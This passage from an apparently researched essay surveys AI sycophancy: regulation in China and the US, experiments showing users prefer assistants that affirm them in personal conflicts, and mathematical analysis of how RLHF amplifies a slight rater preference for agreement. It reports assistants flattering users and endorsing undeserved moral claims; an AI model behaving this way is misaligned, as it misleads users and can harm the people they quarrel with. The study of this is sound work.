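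Users who want less agreement can already ask for it. About 8% of the discussions dealt with custom instructions for reducing sycophancy, and one person reported that ChatGPT now gently corrected their faulty reasoning. Others discovered the chatbot's bias by pretending to be someone else. People who favour user choice can argue that adults should solve the problem this way. But custom instructions, like the "candid" personality, mostly help people who already know there is something to correct.

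### Whose morality?

Even people who think users need more challenge may not trust a government or a company to provide it. Suppose a user skips their brother's wedding because the church holding it condemns the user's own marriage. A regulator who most values family loyalty might want the assistant to speak up for the brother, while one who most values equal treatment might want it to support the user. People who live by values that most of those around them reject would probably be challenged most often.

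China's rules give this worry some substance. The ban on excessive catering appears in the same article as a ban on content that violates "socialist core values", and providers' training data must conform to those values too. In *价值嵌入与程序防御* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University contrasts China's draft rules with laws in New York and California. Xin says American lawmakers treat AI as a neutral tool and let users decide what kind of relationship to have with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. Chinese regulators, in Xin's view, want designers to build values into the product because they regard users as vulnerable and part of a wider society. Xin presents the Chinese approach as fuller protection, but a critic of regulation could quote the same description as a warning. New York's ban on flattering minors has since moved American law some way beyond extreme cases.

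A government could try to avoid taking sides by requiring only that an assistant mention the views of other people involved, without saying who is right, as the warm reply to the wedding question does. But someone still has to decide who counts as involved. In the wedding case this is easy, because nobody doubts that the friend matters. If a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, should the assistant speak for the animals? If a user asks about ending a pregnancy, people who disagree about abortion will also disagree about whether there is another party to speak for.

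Private companies face the same difficulty, and they already make such choices for hundreds of millions of people. If the law stayed as it is, users would still be subject to other people's moral judgments, because an assistant that affirms by default also takes a position on the wedding. But companies could make different choices, so a user who disliked one company's values could switch to another.

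### What people would choose on reflection

The argument for user choice is based on the assumption that people want what they pick in the moment. But people often have desires they would prefer not to have. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. Someone may put their alarm clock across the room because they know that in the morning they will want to switch it off and go back to sleep. Similarly, the user may want reassurance on the night of the wedding, but also want to be the kind of person who would hear the friend out.

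If that is so, an assistant that challenges users could respect their choices better than one that gives them whatever they reward with a thumbs-up. But anyone can claim to know what other people would want on reflection. A government could defend almost any interference by saying that citizens would approve if they thought harder. Defenders of rules therefore need evidence that users would choose to be challenged more under better conditions.

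An experiment could look for it by asking the same people at three times. While participants were calm, researchers would ask whether they wanted an affirming or a challenging assistant for their next quarrel. When a real quarrel arose, participants would choose again, but researchers would randomly assign them one of the two. A month later, participants would read both assistants' answers to their original question and say which they wished they had received.

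The reflective-preference argument would gain support if many people asked for a challenge beforehand, chose affirmation during the quarrel, and wished afterwards that they had been challenged. If they preferred affirmation all three times, it would be hard to argue that companies were exploiting a momentary weakness. People might also ask for a challenge beforehand because it sounds admirable, then choose affirmation and still be glad of it afterwards. To discourage insincere answers, the researchers could hold some participants to their advance choices.

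Random assignment matters because an answer can change how people later judge it. Someone who got the affirming answer may never have called the friend, and so may still blame the friend. The affirmation would then partly explain their satisfaction a month later. Researchers could compare people who got that answer with those who got the challenging one, and could ask both groups again after showing them the friend's account.

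If the experiment did find such a gap, it might be enough to make companies ask people, before a quarrel starts, how they want to be treated. The gap would not necessarily justify a law that requires moral challenge. Noshin and colleagues similarly propose that an assistant ask users about their preferences from time to time during the first weeks, since people often don't know what they like until they have tried it. A company could then let users lock in a request for challenge for a month, so that they couldn't switch it off in the middle of an argument.

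None of this would help the friend if the user, after careful thought, still preferred to be told that they had done nothing wrong. The only reason to intervene would then be the harm to other people. That is a strong reason when an assistant encourages violence, as the attorneys general believe has happened, but a much weaker one when the user fails to apologise, since the law doesn't make people apologise to their friends.

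## Do people choose agreement when they can compare?

The more strongly users prefer agreement, the more a company risks by challenging them. Most researchers have measured this preference by giving each participant one assistant, agreeable or not, and comparing the ratings. This is similar to a company collecting a thumbs-up after a single answer. A few experiments let the same person try several assistants and pick one, which is closer to choosing a product.

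### How often assistants take the user's side

Before testing what people like, Cheng and colleagues checked whether assistants affirm users more than humans do. They put 3,027 requests for personal advice to 11 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and compared the replies with answers from Reddit users and professional advice columnists. GPT-4o classified each answer by whether it explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, explicitly withheld endorsement, or took no clear stance.

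The paper's best-known finding, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, is really a difference in percentage points. According to Cheng and colleagues' preprint, humans affirmed the person in 39% of the answers that took a clear stance, while the models did so in 77% to 94%, or 87% on average. The gap is 48 points, so the models affirmed people more than twice as often. The 49 appears to be the average of this gap and the results of two other tests, 51% and 47%, which the researchers measured from a baseline of zero. The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* repeats "49 percent more often" in its text but correctly uses percentage points in its description of the chart.

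These percentages leave out answers without a clear stance, which were the majority for humans and for every model. Across all answers, GPT-4o explicitly approved of the person's action in 19%, compared with 12% for humans, and explicitly disapproved in only 2%, compared with 19%. Claude's figures were similar. These two models therefore differed from human advisers mainly by disapproving less often. GPT-5 also seldom disapproved (4%), but it approved much more often than humans did (39%).

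In another test, the researchers used 2,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole?" in which the top-voted verdict had blamed the poster. The models cleared the poster in 51% of cases on average. According to The Decoder, Gemini had the lowest rate, at 18%, and Qwen the highest, at 79%. In one post, someone had left their rubbish bags hanging on a tree in a park because they found no bins. The top human commenter said that parks provide no bins so that visitors will take their rubbish home. GPT-4o cleared the poster and called their intention to clean up "commendable".

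The human rate in this test is zero only because the researchers picked posts where the verdict went against the writer. Some of those verdicts are surely debatable, so a perfect adviser would not necessarily score zero. The tests also ran between March and August 2025, and companies have since replaced most of these models. But honest disagreement with Reddit is unlikely to explain half of all cases, especially since Gemini cleared fewer than one in five writers on the same posts.

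### Three experiments on quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, having preregistered their analysis plans. In two of these, participants imagined themselves in one of four conflicts from Reddit. In one, a man staying with his brother told his family that his wife was pregnant, three weeks after his brother's wife had miscarried. Participants read a single reply telling them either that they were in the wrong or that they weren't. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with a version of GPT-4o that either took their side or didn't.

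The table shows how much higher people rated the affirming assistant, in points on scales that run up to 7. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

| Experiment | Quality | Trust in its ability | Trust in its integrity | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, machine-like style (804 people in all styles) | 0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | 0.47 (0.14 to 0.79) | 0.61 (0.23 to 0.98) | 0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
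| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI (801 people) | 0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | 0.68 (0.33 to 1.02) | 0.68 (0.26 to 1.09) | 0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | 0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | 0.43 (0.23 to 0.62) | 0.45 (0.22 to 0.68) | 0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The affirming assistant did better on every measure in every experiment, so the preference is real. The paper reports an advantage of 9 to 15% for quality, 6 to 9% for trust in the first and third experiments, and 13% for willingness to use the assistant again. The 13% is a rise in the average rating, not in the number of people who would come back.

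A live chat with the affirming assistant also led people to rate themselves about one point more "in the right", and about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends, than a chat with the other assistant did. When participants wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

The size of the preference depends on what the researchers compared the affirming assistant with. In the live chat, they told the other version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Yet they had looked for ambiguous conflicts, such as leaving a sibling out of a small party. Because this version didn't weigh each case as a frank adviser would, it was as biased against the user as the affirming one was in the user's favor.

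It is therefore a little surprising that people were only 0.61 points less willing to use it again. For eight rounds, it had kept finding them at fault over something that really happened. If that is a 13% difference, the faultfinding assistant still averaged more than 4.5 out of 7. The difference might have been even smaller for an assistant that blamed people only when they deserved it, but the experiment did not include one.

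Manner seems to matter too. In the first experiment, half of the replies had a machine-like style and half were warm and chatty. A challenge in the machine-like style began "You are in the wrong", while the warm version began by saying that it was "important to be honest with you, as a friend would". The preprint's estimates make it possible to work out the advantage of affirmation separately for each style:

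| Advantage of the affirming reply | Machine-like style | Warm style |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| Trust in its ability | 0.47 | 0.09 |
| Trust in its integrity | 0.61 | −0.02 |
| Would use it again | 0.83 | 0.26 |

When both replies were warm, people had little preference for the one that took their side. But the differences between the columns are uncertain. In the published paper, only the difference in trust in the assistant's integrity remains significant after correcting for testing many outcomes. The pattern arises partly because people liked a warm challenge more than a plain one, and partly because they liked warm affirmation less than plain affirmation. Sun and Wang's participants likewise grew suspicious of a chatbot that both complimented and agreed with them.

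The assistant's tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies are unlikely to solve the problem by changing an assistant's tone, which is true if the assistant keeps affirming people. But the same result suggests that a challenge is about as effective when it is friendly. A company could then get most of the benefit of a challenge with a much smaller drop in ratings.

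Stanford University (2026) reported that participants described both kinds of assistant as objective at the same rate, which suggests that they couldn't tell when an assistant was being too agreeable. The evidence for this is thin, because more than nine in ten people didn't mention objectivity in their written reflections on the live chat. The researchers found remarks about it in 7% of reflections on the affirming assistant and 8% of those on the other. Dan Jurafsky, the paper's senior author, thinks users do know that assistants flatter them, but don't realise that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

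### A choice between three assistants

Each of those 2,405 people dealt with only one assistant, so none could choose between assistants. In the last of the five experiments in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) asked 500 Americans to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on and discuss it with three assistants, labelled only A, B and C, for three exchanges each. The sycophantic assistant supported the person's views, the neutral one offered several perspectives without taking sides, and the challenging one questioned the person's reasoning and gave counterarguments. Participants then said which assistant they would most like to go on talking to.

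The sycophantic assistant won with 273 votes (54.6%), compared with a third in an even split. The published test statistic implies that the other two got 125 and 102 votes. So even if the challenging assistant came last, at least a fifth of people wanted to continue with it. That is the kind of sizeable minority that people who expect disagreement to sell would hope for.

People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging assistant to say it was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. At least some users, then, can tell the difference when they can compare assistants, and they choose based on what they want.

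An earlier experiment in the series supports the same conclusion. When 391 people rated a conversation with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant, the sycophantic one scored higher for recognising their strengths (by 0.73 standard deviations) and for understanding and care (by 0.54). The two assistants did not differ significantly on practical advice and new perspectives. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues also asked a separate group of 228 people what they wanted from either an AI system or someone close to them, and those asked about an AI system cared much less about recognition and understanding. People may therefore choose an assistant for qualities they hadn't thought they wanted from it.

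The neutral assistant was less agreeable than an ordinary one. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o, but the researchers regarded that model as biased towards agreement, so they added a second step that removed any validating or affirming language from the neutral assistant's replies. The vote therefore shows that people prefer a sycophantic assistant to this less agreeable one, but not whether they would prefer it to unmodified GPT-4o.

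The second step may also have made the neutral assistant colder, although all three had the same instructions on tone. A filter for validating language could well delete a sentence like "That quarrel clearly still hurts", which validates a feeling without approving of anything the user did. If so, some people may have voted for sympathy rather than agreement.

#### Three weeks of conversations

The same researchers followed 1,364 people for three weeks. They assigned most of them to one of the three kinds of assistant for 12 conversations and gave the rest no assistant. The conversations were about choices that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone. Throughout the study, people with the sycophantic assistant found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice than people with either of the other two kinds.

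This advantage did not shrink here, though Kelsey Piper's comparison with New Coke would predict that it shrinks as people tire of flattery. People's sense of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic assistant than with the neutral one. Other ratings stayed level or fell slightly. But the sycophantic assistant followed the same style instructions as the others, so it probably didn't gush as ChatGPT did in April 2025. People may tire of extravagant praise but not of an assistant that calmly takes their side.

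About 84% of the people with an assistant completed all 12 conversations, and dropout did not differ significantly between the groups. The challenging assistant evidently didn't drive many people away. But unlike real users, participants were paid to take part, including a $10 bonus for completing every session, and couldn't switch to another assistant within the study.

By the end of the study, people with the sycophantic assistant were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people with the neutral assistant. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70, though they spent as much time with other people as before. If these changes continued over months, the company would gain a more loyal user who might also be harder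 for friends to please.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the sycophantic assistant turned people against whoever they had quarrelled with. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, those who had one conversation with it blamed the other person no more than those who had talked to the neutral assistant, and were no worse at seeing the other side. This complicates Cheng and colleagues' finding that affirmation makes people less willing to make peace. Part of that effect may have come from the faultfinding assistant making people more apologetic. The experiments also measured different things, and someone can understand a friend's point of view but still refuse to apologise.

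### Policy, writing and politics

People don't always rate the most accurate assistant highest, which Naveed and Fain call the accuracy-approval gap. In their policy discussions, the "objective" version of GPT-5.4-mini got lower ratings than the unmodified one, and people found it less respectful and less satisfying than either of the sycophantic versions. The difference was largest for respect, at 0.7 to 0.8 points on a five-point scale, even though the researchers had told the objective version to remain respectful. People may experience persistent disagreement as disrespect however politely an assistant expresses it, or the model's attempt at accuracy may have sounded brusque.

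People exchanged about as many messages with the objective version as with the unmodified one, despite rating it lower. The averages were 3.57 and 3.38 messages per topic, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People lost confidence in their opinion more often with the objective version, in 13.9% of discussions compared with 3.6%. That result is less certain after a correction for multiple tests, but it suggests that people may have rated the objective version lower partly because it made them less sure of their views.

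In a companion experiment, 198 people wrote two emails, one about receiving the wrong headphones and another about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from one of the four versions. Those who got objective feedback added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for those who got mildly sycophantic feedback. The finished emails were equally good across all four versions. Candid feedback is therefore not always more useful, at least for simple tasks that most people can already do. Naveed and Fain also cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness most often as a value they wanted from AI. What people say they want in general is evidently a poor guide to how they will rate a particular conversation.

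People also dislike being contradicted about politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 participants, covering four political topics and four language models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, the topics included gun rights and abortion, and participants stated how strongly they supported gun control and how certain they were before the researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot. The first experiment used sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots based on GPT-4o, according to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*.

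Naveed and Fain list this work among the studies in which people preferred sycophantic responses, and report that sycophantic conversations made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models, without special instructions, had no effect on people's attitudes. Chatbots instructed to be sycophantic, or to be the opposite, sometimes did. Results from these chatbots don't necessarily apply to the assistants people normally use.

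### Different parts of one scale

These preferences for agreement seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which people liked a more sycophantic assistant slightly less than the baseline one. Placing each comparison on a scale from an assistant that always finds fault to one that always agrees makes the results easier to reconcile. In the table, "ordinary" means a commercial model without instructions to agree more or less.

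| Study | Less agreeable assistant | More agreeable assistant | Which did people prefer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live chat | Always finds the user at fault | Affirms about as often as an ordinary one | The more agreeable one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral, with validation removed, or challenging | Sycophantic | The more agreeable one (54.6% chose it) |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy ahead of agreement | Ordinary | The more agreeable one |
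| Naveed and Fain | Ordinary | Mildly or extremely sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary, with instructions to be friendly and brief | More sycophantic | The less agreeable one, by a little |

People preferred the more agreeable assistant whenever the alternative was less agreeable than an ordinary one, but they did not prefer it to an ordinary assistant. Naveed and Fain found both results using the same model and questions, so the difference between the other studies is less likely to be due only to their subject matter.

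The first row depends on a check in which Cheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to write the assistant's next turn in the conversations from the live experiment. Both models endorsed the user's actions about as often as the affirming assistant did, and much more often than the faultfinding one. The other assistant's earlier turns may have influenced them. But Batista and Griffiths' number-sequence experiment offers some support, because unmodified GPT-5.1 helped people no more than a version instructed to confirm their guesses.

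Naveed and Fain's tests of their four versions only partly support the obvious explanation that ordinary assistants are already so agreeable that people hardly notice additional agreement. The first two columns of figures cover requests for advice, statements of opinion and posts whose writers Reddit users had blamed, and the last covers paired accounts of the same conflict.

| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Validated the user | Accepted the user's framing | Told both sides of a conflict they were not at fault |
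|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 50% | 20% | 19% |
| Ordinary | 78% | 50% | 25% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94% | 59% | 41% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 94% | 72% | 63% |

The ordinary version validated people about as often as the sycophantic ones did. But when it had to decide who was at fault, its judgments were much closer to the objective version's. The versions that took the user's side more often earned no better ratings.

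Perhaps people mainly reward an assistant for making them feel understood, which ordinary assistants already do most of the time, and care less about its verdict. This would explain why people cited understanding as their reason for choosing the sycophantic assistant, and why they found a challenge much more acceptable when it was delivered warmly. It is still a guess, because the ratings came from discussions of policy. Someone asking about a four-day week isn't asking for a verdict on their own behaviour, as a user would be if they asked whether it was fair to skip a friend's wedding.

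If the pattern holds for moral questions, companies have a reason not to make their assistants less sycophantic, but no reason to make them more so. This supports the view that the market keeps flattery near its present level. It also supports the more modest part of the view that the market rewards flattery, because a company whose assistant starts to challenge people more should expect lower ratings at first. The size of the drop may depend on how warmly the assistant challenges them.

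### What the experiments leave out

Companies earn money when people come back, but none of these experiments measured whether they did. Cheng and colleagues asked people how likely they were to use the assistant again for similar questions, and Ibrahim and colleagues asked which one people would like to go on talking to. People often fail to do what they say they will. Someone annoyed by an assistant's answer may still use it the next day to write a cover letter because it is already open and has their work history, while someone who enjoyed the agreeable assistant may have no further quarrels to discuss. The ratings show the direction of the incentive, but they can't be used to calculate how many subscribers a company would lose.

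Except in the three-week study, participants also gave their verdict right after the conversation, before they could find out whether the advice was good. The user who skipped the wedding might resent the warm reply that evening and be grateful for it a month later, after making up with the friend. Even the three-week study reset the assistant's memory after each conversation, so it couldn't show how people feel about an assistant that knows their history and has been right about them before. People accept criticism from old friends that they wouldn't take from a stranger, and most of these assistants had no history with their users.

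The less agreeable assistants were also rather crude. The faultfinding one had to blame everyone, the neutral one had its validating language removed, and the challenging one was instructed to point out flaws and contradictions. People may have rated them lower for being unfair, cold or tiresome rather than for disagreeing. Cheng and colleagues varied disagreement and manner independently, but only in single written replies about imaginary conflicts.

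A better test would use an assistant that agrees with people only when they are right. If the friend had spread a lie that made the user lose a job, this assistant would say that staying away was understandable, and if the quarrel had been trivial, it would say so. Over several conversations, people might value its agreement more because they had seen it disagree. An experiment on single conversations can't detect this benefit, because each person sees the assistant either agree or disagree, but not both.

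Cheng and colleagues also had trouble finding a midpoint, and left out a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. A user who asks whether it was fair to skip the wedding and gets a balanced list of considerations may conclude that they did nothing very wrong. If so, a company can't avoid taking a side by making its assistant neutral, and the lower half of the scale may be harder to measure than it appears from the table.

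Researchers could learn more by testing many levels of agreement instead of two or three. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, its researchers Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are running an experiment to measure how sycophantic the leading models are and how people respond to different levels of sycophancy. If they include levels below that of ordinary assistants, they could show whether ratings fall as soon as an assistant becomes a little more critical, or only when it becomes as harsh as those people have so far rejected.

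## Do user ratings make models more flattering?

In most of the experiments above, users preferred the more agreeable assistant by modest margins, but a company that trains a model on such choices can turn that slight preference into a strong tendency to agree. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out mathematically when training amplifies the preference and when it makes a model less sycophantic instead.

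### How a 60% preference becomes an 88% tendency

Suppose users ask questions that contain a mistake, and a model either agrees with them or corrects them. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model turns their choices into scores. A widely used formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians who published it in 1952. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

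chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores one point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%.

To learn whether raters favour agreement, the developer needs mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of these pairs, the reward model must score agreeing answers higher by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.405, to match their choices. This difference is the reward gap.

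The developer then trains the assistant to write answers that score highly, while holding it back from moving too far from its original behaviour. The optimisation strength, written β (beta), measures how much the scores count compared with this restraint. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. For a choice between agreeing and correcting, this means that

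odds of agreeing after training = odds before training × e^(β × reward gap)

With a reward gap of ln(1.5), each unit of β multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. A model that agreed half the time starts with odds of 1 to 1. At a β of 1, the odds become 1.5 to 1, so the model agrees 60% of the time, as often as raters chose agreement. At a β of 5, the odds become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model agrees 88% of the time.

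| How often the model agreed before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 86% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 37% |

Strong training pushes a model towards whichever kind of answer scores higher, even if only slightly. Raters who picked the correction 40% of the time can therefore end up with a model that hardly ever corrects anyone. The table also shows that a model's starting point matters, because this training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already give.

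### The condition for amplification

In practice, agreeing answers differ from one another in quality, and so do corrections. Shapira and colleagues' main theorem allows for this. Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's mistake and 0 for one that corrects it. Then

rise in the agreement rate = Cov(A, e^(β × score)) ÷ average of e^(β × score)

The covariance, Cov, and the average both cover the answers that the model gave before training. Cov is positive, and training makes the model more sycophantic, if the average of e^(β × score) is higher among its agreeing answers than among its corrections. Training makes the model less sycophantic if that average is lower among its agreeing answers. When β is small, comparing the average scores of the two groups is enough.

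If corrections score zero in the example with a β of 1, e^(β × score) is 1.5 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections. The average is 1.25 and the covariance is 0.125. Dividing the covariance by the average gives 0.1, which is the rise from 50% to 60%.

At high values of β, a few outstanding answers can decide the result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, nine out of ten corrections score 0, and the tenth scores 2. Corrections score lower on average, and a β of 1 raises agreement from 50% to 62%. But a β of 5 cuts it to 6%, because training concentrates on the excellent corrections. If raters loved a few unusually kind and perceptive challenges, a company could, in principle, train its model to give many more of them. If the outstanding answers are flattering, a high β makes the model more flattering instead.

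The theorem describes perfect training with unlimited data. Real reward models make mistakes that training can exploit, so an actual model may not change by the amount the formula predicts.

### What raters have rewarded since 2023

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) provided the first substantial support for the idea that ratings cause sycophancy. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's published dataset of human choices, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people chose, although truthfulness also helped. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage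 points.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They gave it 266 common misconceptions, along with answers that persuasively agreed with the user and answers that corrected them. When the correction only stated that the user was wrong, the agreeing answer scored higher 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. A developer might therefore get a less sycophantic model by giving raters better corrections to choose from.

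Training against this preference model had mixed effects. Some kinds of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so its earlier training must have contributed. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers from an older model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured decreased.

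Researchers at Meta have since studied which kinds of agreement raters reward. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) draws its central distinction between agreeing with a claim that deserves agreement and agreeing with one that doesn't. The researchers used an automatic grader to apply this distinction to three sets of human choices. In HH-RLHF, paid workers played users. In Chatbot Arena, later renamed LM Arena, visitors voted on answers. In Community Alignment, people in five countries made the choices for a project on differences in values.

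The first three columns of figures below cover all the comparisons. The last two cover only moral and interpersonal claims, and give the percentage of comparisons that the more agreeable answer won minus the percentage that the less agreeable one won.

| Source of the choices | More agreeable answer won | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable answer won | Margin, contested moral claims | Margin, invalid moral claims |
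|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +3.3 | −2.3 |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in the first two sets, close to the 60% in the worked example, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these results weaken the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. The preference is small, it varies between groups of raters, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right.

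The results for moral claims are more worrying. Visitors to Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 9 points overall, but by 23 points when the user's moral claim was invalid and by 20 when it was contested, as the claims in most quarrels probably are. These figures are less certain than the overall ones because a category needed only a little over 100 comparisons to be included. They also depend on the grader's opinion of which moral claims are invalid. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these choices, so they can't say how much more sycophantic one would become.

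### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured the reward gap directly, using questions with known answers. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure" after a question about whether muscle can turn into fat. In others the user challenged the model's first answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts, then scored them all with publicly available reward models.

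On about 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The proportion was similar for three reward models of very different sizes, the largest with about 7 billion parameters, so using a larger one did not solve the problem. Corrective answers scored higher on the other 60 to 70% of prompts, where training should make a model less sycophantic.

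To test that prediction, the researchers separated the prompts by the direction of the gap. They had a different model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the highest-scoring one. This method, called best-of-N selection, optimises harder as the number of answers, N, increases. As predicted, a larger N made the chosen answers more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others.

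The size of the gap is less certain than this test suggests. The researchers instructed the model to be supportive for one group of answers and accurate for the other, so the agreeing answers may also have sounded more encouraging, and a reward model could have scored them higher for their tone. Some questions had no mistake to correct, including one that asked the model for its favourite colour. The experiment also included no moral questions. The only evidence here on those is the choices that Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed.

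### When the person who asked also rates the answer

Shapira and colleagues suspect that ratings are more biased when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will tend to choose the answer that repeats it, because that answer seems true to them. Users who rate answers to their own prompts always share the belief, while there is a fair chance that a stranger doesn't.

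Consumer ratings are of this second kind. People who press thumbs-up on ChatGPT or Claude are judging an answer to their own question, and if they asked about a quarrel they were in, they also have a personal interest in the verdict. The user who skipped a friend's wedding would be rating an answer about their own behaviour. A paid rater reading the same conversation has nothing to feel guilty about and might side with the friend.

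Shapira and colleagues did not test this conjecture. The figures for invalid moral claims fit it fairly well, since the margin for agreement was much larger among Chatbot Arena's visitors, who brought their own questions, than among HH-RLHF's paid workers. The figures for high-stakes conversations fit it too. As the stakes rose from low to high, the margin doubled in Chatbot Arena, from 8 to 16 points, but fell from 13 to 3 in HH-RLHF. People may want agreement most when the question matters to them, and it may not matter to someone playing a part.

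But Chatbot Arena differs from HH-RLHF in many other ways, including the questions people asked and the models that answered them. Its overall margin was also slightly smaller, which we would not expect if the conjecture were true. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment on misconceptions, independent raters, who had not stated the misconceptions themselves, also sometimes chose the agreeing answer. They did so more often as the misconceptions got harder.

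A company could settle the matter cheaply by asking users to choose between two answers to their own question about a quarrel, one that affirms them and one that doesn't, and then asking strangers to choose between the same two. If the users chose the affirming answer much more often than the strangers did, the company would know that it needs to correct thumbs-up and thumbs-down data before training on it, at least for personal advice.

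A rater's state, perhaps anger after a quarrel, could also bias their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes a way to audit ratings for shifts in raters' states, which a reward model could learn and training could amplify in the same way.

### The agreement penalty and its missing label

Shapira and colleagues propose to stop the amplification by subtracting a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a user who is wrong. In the worked example, the right penalty equals the reward gap, 0.405. Agreeing answers and corrections then have the same score, so the model still agrees 50% of the time after training, whatever the value of β.

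Where scores vary within each group, the penalty is

penalty = (1 ÷ β) × ln(average of e^(β × score) for agreeing answers ÷ the same average for corrections)

or zero if this is negative. The researchers prove that, of all the ways to stop training from increasing sycophancy, this one changes the trained model least. It would therefore preserve as much as possible of what the model learned from ratings about being clear or helpful. It would not remove the sycophancy that was there before. To get below 50% in the example, the developer would have to subtract more than 0.405. A penalty of twice the gap would bring agreement down to 12% at a β of 5.

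The researchers have not tested their penalty, but they cite earlier experiments by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar one reduced sycophancy. Training with the penalty requires a way to detect agreement and labels marking when the user is wrong. Agreement is difficult to detect because a model can endorse a user's view without saying so. For example, "Only you know what that friendship was like" leans slightly toward the user's view.

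A developer can get the label for a question about muscle and fat from an answer key, but there is no answer key for whether someone was wrong to skip a wedding. That depends on what the friend did, which the developer can't check, and on how much people owe old friends, which reasonable people disagree about. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave their grader separate labels for contested claims, claims based on faith or values, and personal experiences that nobody can verify, rather than forcing such questions into "valid" or "invalid". A careful developer who did the same would have no clear reason to apply the penalty to most quarrels.

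The developer could instead penalise agreement in every moral conversation, without trying to establish who was wrong. This would work tolerably if raters favoured affirmation more strongly when it was deserved. For example, if they chose it in 80% of pairs when the user was right and 60% when the user was wrong, then at a β of 5, a penalty of 0.405 would take a model that had affirmed both groups half the time to affirming the first group 99% of the time and the second 50%. But if raters chose affirmation 60% of the time in both cases, the penalty would reduce deserved and undeserved affirmation equally. Someone who asked whether they were right to leave a violent partner would be less likely to get the reassurance that raters had correctly preferred.

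Users who rate answers about their own quarrels probably can't tell deserved agreement from flattery. In Chatbot Arena, users preferred agreement by 12 points when they made valid claims about their own actions or work, half the margin for invalid moral claims. The two categories cover different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no evidence that users reward agreement more when it is deserved.

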